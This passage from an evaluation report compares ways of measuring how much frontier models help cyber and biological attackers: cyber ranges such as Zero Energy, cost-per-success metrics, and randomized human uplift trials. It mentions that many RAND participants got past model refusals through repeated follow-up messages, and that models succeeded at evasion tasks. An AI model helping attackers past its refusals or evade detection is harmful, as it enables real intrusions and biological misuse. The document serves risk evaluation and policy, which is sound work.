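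AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved the range in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

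| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that solved the range | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time per solution | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost per solution | $429 | $168 |

Zero Energy therefore went from impossible to routine in one model generation. It clearly separates GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors, but it cannot show the ceiling of either Astra model. On this test, the two Astra models now differ only in how long they take and how much they cost.

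The result is still better evidence of new ability than a completion of The Last Ones, because no one had laid out a route in advance. The models received an objective but no guidance on how to reach it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

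Constantin reports that AISI thinks Zero Energy supports OpenAI's decision to rate the two models Critical for cyber. The results seem especially relevant to the condition in OpenAI's threshold about new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets. But even if AISI did not plan for a strategy, the world's best intruders might still have found it. To compare the models with those intruders, AISI would need to know how an expert human team performs on the same network.

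Another way to avoid saturation is to test models on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the challenges rated Easy, Medium and Hard. Most of the Medium and Hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any rated Elite, so the suite can still measure improvement.

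It also comes closer to testing for something new to the world. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several flaws, some in widely used software, that were new as far as the software's makers knew. Finding and exploiting them did not require a new kind of skill.

### A proposal to act on the first completion

Anterola and colleagues want companies to adopt a shared minimum cyber threshold based on The Last Ones. A model would need stronger safeguards once the rate at which it fully completes the test is distinguishable from zero. Before starting, evaluators would set the budget at 100 million tokens and fix the number of runs and the software through which the model operates.

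This is the lowest of several proposed levels. One higher level would apply when models can find unknown flaws by themselves, and another when they can complete intrusions against well-defended targets. In July, the paper judged that AI systems had reached the level for finding flaws, at least in open-source software, but not the intrusion level. Zero Energy is evidence that some models have since come much closer to the intrusion level.

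One argument for acting on any completion is that it marks a clear change. No model released before 2026 had completed the range, and a company would have trouble disputing whether a model had finished. If the threshold were a 5% success rate, people could argue about why it was not 3% or 10%. However, the token budget and the difficulty of the range are also choices, and they can matter just as much. A model that never finishes with 100 million tokens might finish with 300 million, so fixing the budget makes the rule consistent but still leaves it just as arbitrary.

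Anterola and colleagues also argue that the first completions of the range, in April 2026, coincided with OpenAI and AISI independently recognising an important change in capability. But OpenAI had been treating models as High in cyber since February, two months before any model finished the range, so the proposed rule would have been triggered later than OpenAI's own classification.

The test requires the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to keep the result from depending on "a single noisy draw". The interval is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the observed result. At the usual 95% level, its lower end is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would happen 2.5% of the time.

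For one success in *n* runs, the lower end *L* satisfies:

1 − (1 − L)ⁿ = 0.025, so L = 1 − 0.975^(1/n)

*L* is about 0.0025 with ten runs and about 0.00025 with a hundred. It gets smaller as the number of runs grows, but it is zero only if there are no successes.

| Completions | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 1 of 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
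| 2 of 10 | 2.5% to 56% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The confidence interval therefore adds nothing to the trigger. Its lower bound exceeds zero exactly when the model finishes at least once, so the rule does not screen out one lucky run. Kimi K3, with one completion in ten, would meet it, as would a model with seven.

The outcome also depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of triggering the rule in ten runs and a 63% chance in a hundred. A company that wanted to avoid the trigger would have a reason to ask for fewer runs, so it matters who sets the number.

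Acting on a single success can still be reasonable. If the aim is to detect whether a model can do something at all, one genuine completion is enough, even if it was lucky. The success could be misleading if a fault in the range let the model skip the difficult part. A confidence interval won't reveal such a fault, but evaluators can check for it by examining how the model succeeded.

A rule meant to ignore very rare successes needs a minimum success rate above zero or a minimum number of completions. Requiring two completions in ten runs would nearly always exclude a model with a 1% success rate, but it would also miss a model with a 20% rate about 38% of the time. With 30 runs and the same requirement, the 20% model would pass about 99% of the time and the 1% model about 4% of the time. At $85 a run, 30 runs would cost $2,550, which is little for a company deciding whether to release a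 frontier model.

The opposite mistake, missing a model that can finish, may be more serious. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6's success rate as below 5% because it completed none of its ten runs, but the confidence interval extends to 31%. A model that finishes one run in ten would fail all ten about 35% of the time, and the proposed rule would then require no additional safeguards for it.

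### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and it does not penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. In a real network, an attacker who makes a conspicuous mistake may lose access, and the defenders may fix the weakness before the next attempt. If each of 32 steps carried an independent 2% risk of detection, an intruder would complete them all unnoticed about 52% of the time, or about 19% of the time if the risk were 5% per step. A model that succeeds in the range by trying many things until one works could do much worse where it can be detected.

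Zero Energy partly closes this gap. Its machines had automated protection, but Zorz notes that no human or AI security team was there to respond to an intrusion. Some protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was smaller and tidier than most companies' networks and, unlike most of them, did not rely on cloud services.

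The tests also leave out the consequences of failure. A failed run uses some tokens, and the next one starts with a fresh copy of the network. Criminals who fail may reveal their methods or lead the police to them, and a state may risk retaliation. These risks could deter people from attempting an attack that a model is able to carry out, so a completed range does not predict how often anyone will try.

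Other omissions make models look weaker than they would be in practice. AISI tests models without human help, but an attacker could step in when a model gets stuck. AISI also says that better supporting software or larger budgets might have improved the Zero Energy results. RAND observed one model saving time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which a test that starts with a clean network would miss. No published range result shows whether, in a real attack, these omissions matter more than the ones that make models look stronger.

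When a model fails, the reason is often unclear. AISI cautions that a run may stall because the model lacks cyber skill or because it can't keep a long plan going. The difference matters because a person with modest knowledge might be able to keep the plan on track but not supply expert skill.

### The upper biological thresholds

Evaluators cannot safely let a model carry out a biological attack from start to finish, so companies have to argue from partial evidence that their models fall short of the upper thresholds. These arguments are harder to check than a count of completed runs.

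Anthropic's upper threshold applies to models that can significantly help capable groups, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, develop weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. According to Anterola and colleagues, version 3.2 of the company's policy, from April 2026, does not name the tests that would show a model had crossed this threshold. Instead, the company has to make "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly increase the likelihood of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams.

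In its safety report for Claude Opus 4.7, published the same month, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the upper threshold. But it acknowledged that, taking the wording "at face value", this model and many others already gave such actors significant help. Anthropic considered that reading too literal and said it would probably revise the text. Its conclusion may be right, but it depends on what the company thinks the threshold was meant to cover, which outsiders can't test.

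OpenAI presented its biological tests of GPT-5.5 as ruling out the Critical level, but Anterola and colleagues found that none of OpenAI's published evaluations had defined that level in measurable terms. Google DeepMind has no equivalent upper threshold. Its only biological threshold concerns actors with low to medium resources, and in November 2025 the company judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even that.

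Most biological tests measure knowledge, and researchers have not agreed on how to test AI's effect on some of the later, more practical stages of an attack. Knowledge tests cannot measure how strong the practical barriers are, though a company can reasonably argue that knowledge alone does not remove them. A high score therefore does not prove that a model would enable a new kind of attack, but the lack of a demonstrated attack is weak evidence that it would not.

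## Tests of how much cheaper a model makes an attack

A test that checks only whether a model can succeed at least once gives the same result for a model that completes an intrusion once in ten runs and a model that completes it every time. To tell the two apart, evaluators have to record the cost of the runs as well as their outcomes. There are two main published designs. Google DeepMind divides typical attacks into stages and looks for savings at the most expensive ones. Irregular divides the total cost of all a model's attempts by the number of successes.

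### A price index for attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues see a collapse in costs as the main danger of AI in cyber offence, and they propose tracking those costs much as economists track inflation. A consumer price index measures the price of a basket of goods and services that represents what households buy. Statisticians reprice the basket at regular intervals and give more weight to items that take a larger share of spending, so a 10% rise in rents moves the index more than a doubling in the price of salt.

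In the DeepMind framework, the basket holds typical cyberattacks, and each attack is a chain of stages that take time, money and expertise. The paper gives no formula for an index, but the simplest one for a single attack would be:

cost index = 100 × sum over all stages of (share of original cost × cost with AI ÷ cost without AI)

Suppose preparing the tools accounts for 50% of the cost of an attack, research on the target for 20%, and everything else for 30%. A model that halves the cost of preparing the tools lowers the index from 100 to 75, while a model that makes the research free lowers it only to 80. Even if both stages became free, the index would still be 30. A model can do very well at a stage that hardly affects the total, so evaluators using the framework identify the expensive stages before choosing tests.

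Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with lists of major incidents and investigations of real breaches. From these they chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and floods of traffic that knock a service offline. They prioritised types that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI.

The 12,000 records are a large but selective body of evidence. The dataset the paper cites covers activity on Gemini, Google's own model, by known hacking groups from more than 20 countries. It shows where established groups have tried to use AI, whether or not the attempt helped them. It contains much less about novices or attackers who preferred another company's model.

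### Finding the expensive stages

Rodriguez and colleagues then asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate the cost of repeating 13 famous attacks from 2010 onwards. They assumed that a colleague of median skill would do the work without AI. For each stage, the experts gave one range for days of labour and another for direct expenses such as hardware. Two experts estimated the cost of seven of the attacks. One expert estimated the cost of each of the other six, and a second person then reviewed the estimate.

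The researchers converted labour into money at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost. Preparing the attack tools was the most common bottleneck and made up 36% of the cost on average. Gathering information about the target came second, at 19%.

These averages depend heavily on a few cases. The final stage, in which the attackers pursue their goal inside the network, cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 if the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020 is excluded. The averages also depend on the choice of expert. A criminal with little training would take longer than a Google engineer at some stages and might be unable to finish others, so the people AI might help most could face bottlenecks at different stages.

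For each bottleneck, the framework calls for tests that measure how long the model takes compared with a person or with ordinary tools, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets. Evaluators would then combine the results into a "cost differential score". A higher score would mean the model could do more to change the economics of attacks.

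The comparison with inflation has two weaknesses. Attackers, like consumers, can buy more of whatever becomes cheaper, so a basket with fixed proportions would understate how far their costs had fallen. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating the basket, which would help. The second weakness is a harder problem. A price index needs an earlier price for comparison, so it cannot measure ceiling-raising uplift when nobody could carry out the attack before.

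### What the 2025 tests measured

Rodriguez and colleagues tried the framework on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used 50 unpublished challenges from the company Pattern Labs and allowed the model 30 commands for each. It solved 11: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 rated Easy, 4 of the 28 rated Medium and 1 of the 12 rated Hard. It often made simple errors in the wording of its commands or kept trying small variations on a generic plan.

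The success rate was 40% on challenges about evasion (staying hidden), 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting software flaws. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), a summary for a general audience, points out that existing evaluations often overlooked evasion, where AI could be particularly effective.

The result is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do. It came about a year before any model completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step range. Its authors concluded that the AI of the time mainly increased the speed and scale of attacks and did not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

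The tests support the second half of this conclusion better than the first. A model that fails 11 of 12 hard challenges is unlikely to give an expert new abilities, at least when it is limited to 30 commands. But the researchers mainly reported success rates, plus a heatmap of potential cost reductions that they inferred from the model's performance. They published no cost differential score and no figures for the money or time the model would save an attacker.

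The survey therefore estimated what each stage costs without AI, but the tests did not show what the same stage costs with AI. That cost can't be worked out from a success rate alone. Help that works 40% of the time could save an attacker a lot of money if each attempt costs a few cents and failures do no harm, but it could save nothing if a skilled person has to spend a day checking every attempt.

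### Expected cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a simpler measure, which leaves out the baseline and concentrates on the bill for running the model:

expected cost per success = total cost of all runs ÷ number of successful runs

The expected cost of a successful attack is the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. If a run costs $1 and one in a hundred succeeds, an attacker who keeps trying will spend $100 on average to get the first success. Irregular gives two examples from its own tests of a leading model. One challenge involved a misused cryptographic scheme, and the other involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw.

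| | Cryptography | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a run | $3.81 | $40.18 |
| Success rate | 1.7% | 4.16% |
| Average runs per success | 59 | 24 |
| Expected cost per success | $224 | $965 |
| Average cost of a successful run | $2.87 | $7.15 |

A model that succeeds 1.7% of the time may have the necessary skill but apply it inconsistently, whereas a person who fails an exam 59 times probably lacks the skill. If the model does have the skill, the main obstacle is the price of trying again, and many criminals could afford $224. The cryptographic challenge has the lower success rate of the two, yet each success there costs less than a quarter as much.

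The last row of the table gives the cost of a successful run, which leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Successful runs are cheap because the model stops once it reaches the goal, while failed runs often continue to the limit. On the network challenge, the expected cost per success is 135 times the cost of a successful run, so reporting only the $7.15 would make the attack look far cheaper than it is.

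The step limit also affects the expected cost. Irregular allowed up to 100 steps on the first challenge and 1,000 on the second, which explains part of the difference in cost. A lower limit makes each failure cheaper but may cut off runs that would have succeeded, so it can raise or lower the expected cost.

The expected cost is an average, so an unlucky attacker will pay more. If the runs are independent, 59 attempts at the cryptographic challenge give a 64% chance of at least one success. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 175 attempts and $670.

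The estimate can also be much less precise than it looks. Evaluators typically run a challenge a few dozen or a hundred times, so a very low success rate rests on one or two successes. If the 1.7% came from one success in 60 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would extend from about 0.04% to 8.9%, and the expected cost from about $43 to $9,000. $224 would still be the best single estimate, but it could not show whether the true expected cost was above or below a threshold of, say, $500.

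If no run succeeds, the formula divides by zero. Irregular asks evaluators to state how much they spent before they stopped, since a task that is still unsolved after $10,000 worth of attempts is very different from one that is unsolved after $2 worth. The spending also gives a rough minimum for the expected cost per success. After *n* failures, where *n* is large, one can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/*n*, which makes the expected cost at least about a third of the money already spent. That is about $3,300 in the first case and 67 cents in the second.

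Measuring uplift requires comparing the expected cost per success with what the attacker would have paid without the model. DeepMind's survey gives prices without AI, so its salary figure allows a rough comparison with Irregular's tests, which give prices with AI. With 250 eight-hour working days a year, $500,000 comes to $250 an hour, so the two successes cost about as much as one hour and four hours of an expert's time. The model saves money if the expert would have needed longer than that, but Irregular does not report how long an expert would need for these challenges. Criminals may also pay their specialists much less than Google does.

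### When the cost figure misleads

The calculation assumes that an attacker can fail as often as they like. Irregular considers this reasonable for criminals who attack many systems and do not care which ones they get into. It is much less reasonable for an intelligence service with one important target, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders, close off the route or cause a political crisis.

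The effect of detection can be large even when the chance of it is small. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that a failed attempt puts an end to the whole campaign. Then:

chance of ever succeeding = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

A patient attacker with a 2% chance of success per attempt and no risk of detection eventually succeeds. If each failure has a 5% chance of ending the campaign, the chance of ever succeeding falls to 29%, however much money the attacker has. For such a campaign, the success rate in the first few attempts matters more than the cost.

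Most tests lack live defences, which would also make each success more expensive. A cost measured on an undefended network is therefore likely to be too low for a defended one, and the test cannot measure by how much.

Prices also change, so a reassuring figure in an old report may no longer hold. A task that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. Irregular suggests repeating the tests regularly or publishing token counts alongside dollar costs, so that readers can apply current prices.

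Tokens are also only part of an attacker's costs, and the other costs vary by attacker. A skilled group can invest in better supporting software and then pay less per attempt than the evaluators did, while a novice who cannot reproduce the evaluators' set-up will pay more. Tests with the safeguards switched off omit the cost of bypassing them.

### Costs in system cards

Few of the system cards that companies publish with their models contain much information about the cost of attacks. Irregular names two exceptions from 2025. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the average cost of a trial and of a successful trial on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, gave the cost per success on Irregular's challenges. A week later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) did the same for GPT-5.2-Codex, a version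 for programming.

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | $10.80 | $5.90 |
| Network attack simulation | $3.70 | $32.80 |
| Evasion | $12.90 | $17.90 |

The network cost figures are nearly nine times as high for GPT-5.2-Codex as for GPT-5.2, but they aren't comparable because Irregular gave GPT-5.2-Codex only medium and hard challenges. The GPT-5.2 figures also assume GPT-5's token prices.

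Another problem is that both sets of averages include only the challenges that the model solved, so they can be compared only when they cover the same tasks. Suppose one model solves an easy task for $5 and fails a hard one, while its successor solves the easy task for $4 and the hard one for $100. The successor is cheaper on the easy task and can now do the hard one, yet its average cost per success has risen from $5 to $52.

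OpenAI's reporting of costs became less specific in 2026. In the cards for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI gave Irregular's success rates but no costs. The April card for GPT-5.5 compares costs without giving dollar figures. It puts the cost per success significantly below GPT-5.4's, and lower by a factor of 2.7 on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long, multi-stage scenarios. In the July card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI left cost per success out of its summary of Irregular's tests. It did plot some other cyber scores against the number of tokens the models produced, so readers can see how performance grows with token use, whatever the price per token.

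The GPT-5.5 comparison gives no dollar figures, but its success rates help explain the drop in cost per success. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 solved 7 of the 11 long scenarios at least once, compared with 5 for GPT-5.4, and the average success rate rose from 9% to 26%. At the same cost per run, that increase alone would have cut the cost per success by a factor of 2.9, close to the reported 2.7. Most of the saving therefore probably came from more frequent success rather than cheaper runs, although the averages may not cover identical sets of scenarios.

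Costs do not fall with every release. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model's average cost per success was about the same as GPT-5.5's, or slightly higher. The next model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, which use real products, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular also describes Astra's successful runs as "substantially less expensive", assuming the same price per token for both models. This assumption isolates the saving from using fewer tokens, but it does not show what an attacker would pay. The comparison also leaves out the cost of failed runs.

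Government testers have published more dollar figures, such as those for Zero Energy, where the two Astra models now differ only in cost and time. The technology site NovaKnown reports that AISI recorded a run in which GPT-5.5 solved a difficult multi-step task in under 11 minutes for $1.73. That figure covers one successful run, so calculating the expected cost of a solution would also require the success rate.

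### Cost tests and first-success tests compared

OpenAI's own range tests are an example of first-success testing. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if the model completes it at least once in 16 trials. A model that succeeds once and a model that succeeds 16 times both pass. If their runs cost the same, each success costs 16 times as much with the first model.

Chance can decide the result for a model that rarely succeeds, as with the proposed rule for The Last Ones. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI reports that the model passed 73% of scenarios, down from 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex, a difference of one scenario out of 15. The drop could reflect a real loss of ability or one unlucky set of trials.

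The two designs respond differently to the same changes:

| Change | First-success test | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| The model completes a task for the first time, at great expense | Detects it | Gives a high figure, which may look reassuring |
| The model succeeds more often on a task it could already do | Shows no change | Falls |
| Tokens become ten times cheaper | Shows no change if the token limit is fixed | Falls tenfold |
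| The model gets further but never finishes | Shows no change | Gives no figure |
| The possible damage per success grows | Shows no change | Shows no change |

A first-success test suits a threshold for new ability and doesn't require anyone to estimate a price. But once a model has passed, the cost of the attack could fall from $100,000 to $1,000 without changing the result. Irregular regards that drop as a real difference in a model's consequences.

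A cost test remains informative after a model first succeeds at an attack, but it can make a serious new ability look unimportant. If a model completed an unprecedented attack once for every $1 million spent, it would appear much less dangerous than a model that sent fraudulent emails for a cent each. Yet a government could pay the $1 million even if a criminal gang might not. Interpreting the cost therefore requires a particular attacker's budget and a rough estimate of the damage a successful attack would do.

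Irregular's *Offense at Scale* makes a broader objection to tests that count only complete attacks. A model can make an attack cheaper without carrying out all of it, since a person can direct the operation and use the model for the steps that would otherwise require a scarce specialist. Such a model might fail every full run in a cyber range and still remove most of an attack's cost. Expected cost per success also misses this help if evaluators calculate it only for complete, unaided attacks. DeepMind's approach of testing the expensive stages separately is better suited to detecting such help.

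Separate tests by stage also show uneven progress. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success on Irregular's short challenges rose from 94% to 100% for network attacks and from 85% to 100% for vulnerability research, but only from 51% to 52% for evasion. An attack that depends on staying hidden may therefore have become cheaper by much less than the first two results suggest.

OpenAI and Irregular disagree about how reliable a model must be to be useful to an attacker. In December 2025, OpenAI kept GPT-5.2-Codex below its High level for cyber partly because the model was not consistent enough. It argued that even occasional mistakes, if they form a pattern, are incompatible with cyber operations at scale. Irregular argues that an attacker who operates at scale can tolerate a low success rate if attempts are cheap. OpenAI's view fits a long, stealthy campaign, in which one mistake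 can expose everything the attacker has done so far, while Irregular's fits an attacker who tries many weakly defended targets and moves on. A model could be too unreliable for the first kind of attacker but cheap enough for the second, so a company has to specify which kind its threshold is about before it can decide what success rate is low enough to be safe.

Evaluators can get the results of both designs from one set of runs. They would need to publish the number of runs, the number of successes, the limit on each run and the tokens used. Readers could then see whether the model had succeeded at all, calculate the cost at current prices, and judge whether that cost estimate rested on a single lucky run.

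## Trials that compare people with and without AI

A human uplift trial measures what people can do with a model, whereas cyber ranges and cost-per-success tests measure what the model does by itself. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI, give everyone the same task, and compare how many finish, how good their work is and how long it takes. If participants chose for themselves, the AI users might do better because they were more motivated or better with computers. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, so a large enough gap between the groups is good evidence of the model's effect.

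In trials of dangerous capabilities, the group without AI usually keeps ordinary internet access, and everyone works on a harmless stand-in for the real task.

### Time, completion and quality

AI provides cost-lowering uplift when it saves time for people who would have succeeded anyway, and ceiling-raising uplift when it enables people to succeed who would otherwise have failed. Most trials measure a mixture of the two.

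Suppose 100 people attempt a task with an eight-hour limit. Twenty of them would finish with or without AI, and AI would cut their time from six hours to three. Another ten would finish only with AI, in seven and a half hours. The other 70 would fail either way.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who finish | 20 | 30 |
| Average time of everyone who finishes | 6 hours | 4.5 hours |
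| Average time of the 20 who can finish either way | 6 hours | 3 hours |

AI doubled the speed of everyone who could already do the task, but researchers who timed only the finishers would conclude that it made people about 1.3 times as fast, because the ten new finishers are slow and raise the average time. Researchers could not fill in the last row in a real trial, because each person works under only one condition and nobody knows how they would have done under the other. The gap of ten finishers is also a net figure. AI might have helped 15 people to finish and misled five who would have finished without it.

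A time limit can also make cost-lowering uplift look like ceiling-raising uplift. Someone who needs nine hours for a task fails under an eight-hour limit, so a model that saves them two hours appears to give them a new ability. An attacker with months to work could finish without the model. A generous limit therefore makes completion a better measure of whether the model raises the ceiling.

Many trials grade written answers or plans instead of having people carry out the task. This is safer and cheaper, but a higher grade doesn't necessarily mean that a failing plan has become a working one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through fluent or lengthy writing without improving the ability researchers want to measure.

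### RAND's trial of offensive cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 people who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Some were novices and others had a technical background. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half worked without AI. Both groups had eight hours for challenges in network operations, operating systems and software flaws, which made up three complete attack chains of differing difficulty.

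Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Most of the estimated effects on chain completion were not statistically significant. If there were about 40 people in each combination of skill level and condition, the margin of error on the novices' result would be roughly 20 points either way. The margin on the 13-point difference between the two groups' gains would be about 30 points, so the trial is weak evidence that novices gain more.

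Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not significant either, and they have the problem described above because they compare only people who finished.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the model gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to keep going, rather than improving their performance at every stage. That could lead more people to attempt an attack without much changing how many complete a difficult one.

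The models' safeguards were on. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages to get past a refusal. The results therefore reflect both the help the models could give and the effect of their safeguards.

RAND recommends that AI companies keep developing advanced cyber capabilities but avoid enabling new attackers. It advises security teams to patch known flaws and prepare for more persistent intruders. It advises researchers to agree on standard measures and focus on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. It also asks regulators to require companies to report the uplift their models may provide, and proposes a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity.

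### Laboratory trials in biology

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biological laboratory. Five used the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five used only the internet. Each had two attempts at a harmless three-day procedure.

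On the first attempt, three of the five participants with AI completed every stage, compared with one of the five without. After the second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. If AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 26% of the time. Specialists helped participants who got stuck, so the completion rates overstate what either group could have done without that help.

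*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later and much larger trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with AI and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet only. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests). The trial had five tasks, three of which formed the core sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

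Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the group without AI (6.6%) completed the core sequence. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

There are signs of a smaller benefit in the other outcomes. In the core task that most people completed, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately, and if the tests were independent, at least one result this strong would appear by chance about 10% of the time.

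The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average. Unlike RAND's comparison of finishers, this calculation includes everyone and counts people who never succeeded as still working when the study ended. This avoids the bias in the earlier example, but the six-day difference can come from faster work, more people succeeding, or both.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how many people reached each one. For 21 of the steps, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. As in RAND's trial, AI seems to have helped people begin and make progress, but it is less clear that it helped them finish. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

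One explanation for the weak results was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and that models from 2026 advise more accurately. A repeat of the trial with newer models could find more uplift if bad advice was a large part of the problem, but better text might not help much if the problem was mostly a lack of practical skill.

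### Trials of knowledge and planning

A trial OpenAI published in January 2024 gave 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students tasks about creating biological threats. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among the biologists and by 0.25 among the students, but neither increase was statistically significant.

Later models produced a much clearer effect on questions and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 biology novices worked on eight sets of problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten alternated between working with and without AI, and the other 47 did only one or the other. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it.

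Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), not of success rates. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5, still far larger than Active Site's pooled estimate of 1.42.

Zhang's participants and Active Site's used many of the same models, so newer models do not explain this contrast. AI can help a novice answer hard biology questions without enabling them to do the laboratory work. The uplift disappeared on one task in Zhang's study, perhaps because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. On the other tasks, much of AI's contribution may have been finding the right information.

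In a larger trial of planning, Amazon researchers and outside specialists had 527 people with limited scientific training write plans for fictional biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear scenarios (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). One group used an unreleased model from the start, and another had only the internet. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which participants had used AI.

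Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material if the model raised a score by at least a tenth of the scale and the increase was statistically significant. They applied these criteria both to writing a new plan and to revising an old one. Only the radiological results met them. There was no material uplift in biology, even though specialists judged 19% of the model's assistance to be of expert standard. The developers then added safety training and filters, and when the model was retested, it no longer met the criteria in any field.

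The revision test cannot separate the model's help from the benefit of another day's work, because nobody revised a plan without the model on the second day. In at least one field, the two tests gave significant results in opposite directions. If uplift is required in both, a model that greatly helps people start a plan could pass as safe because it does not help them revise one.

### Whether to test novices or experts

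One reason to test both novices and experts is that OpenAI's High level for biology concerns novices, while part of its Critical level concerns experts. A trial with only novices cannot show that a model falls short of the expert part of the Critical level.

The main argument for concentrating on novices is that there are far more of them. Suppose there are 10 million novices and 10,000 specialists, and one person in a million in each group wants to carry out an attack. On average, that makes ten novices and 0.01 specialists. If AI raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points for each of those novices and 50 percentage points for each specialist, it adds 0.01 expected successes among novices and 0.005 among specialists, even though each novice gains far less.

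The answer changes if specialists can do more damage. If a specialist's attack were ten times as destructive as a novice's, specialists would account for five times as much of the added harm as novices. The equal rate of malicious intent is also an assumption, and trained scientists have taken part in past weapons programmes.

Another reason to test experts is that a company that waits for novices to succeed in a trial could get its warning late. A specialist may need help with only one step, while a novice needs help with nearly all of them. As models improve, they may be able to give the specialist that help long before they can guide a novice through the whole task. Experts are also better at recognising bad advice and asking useful follow-up questions. Hong and colleagues suggest this may explain why AI has helped trained researchers more than it helped the participants in their own trial.

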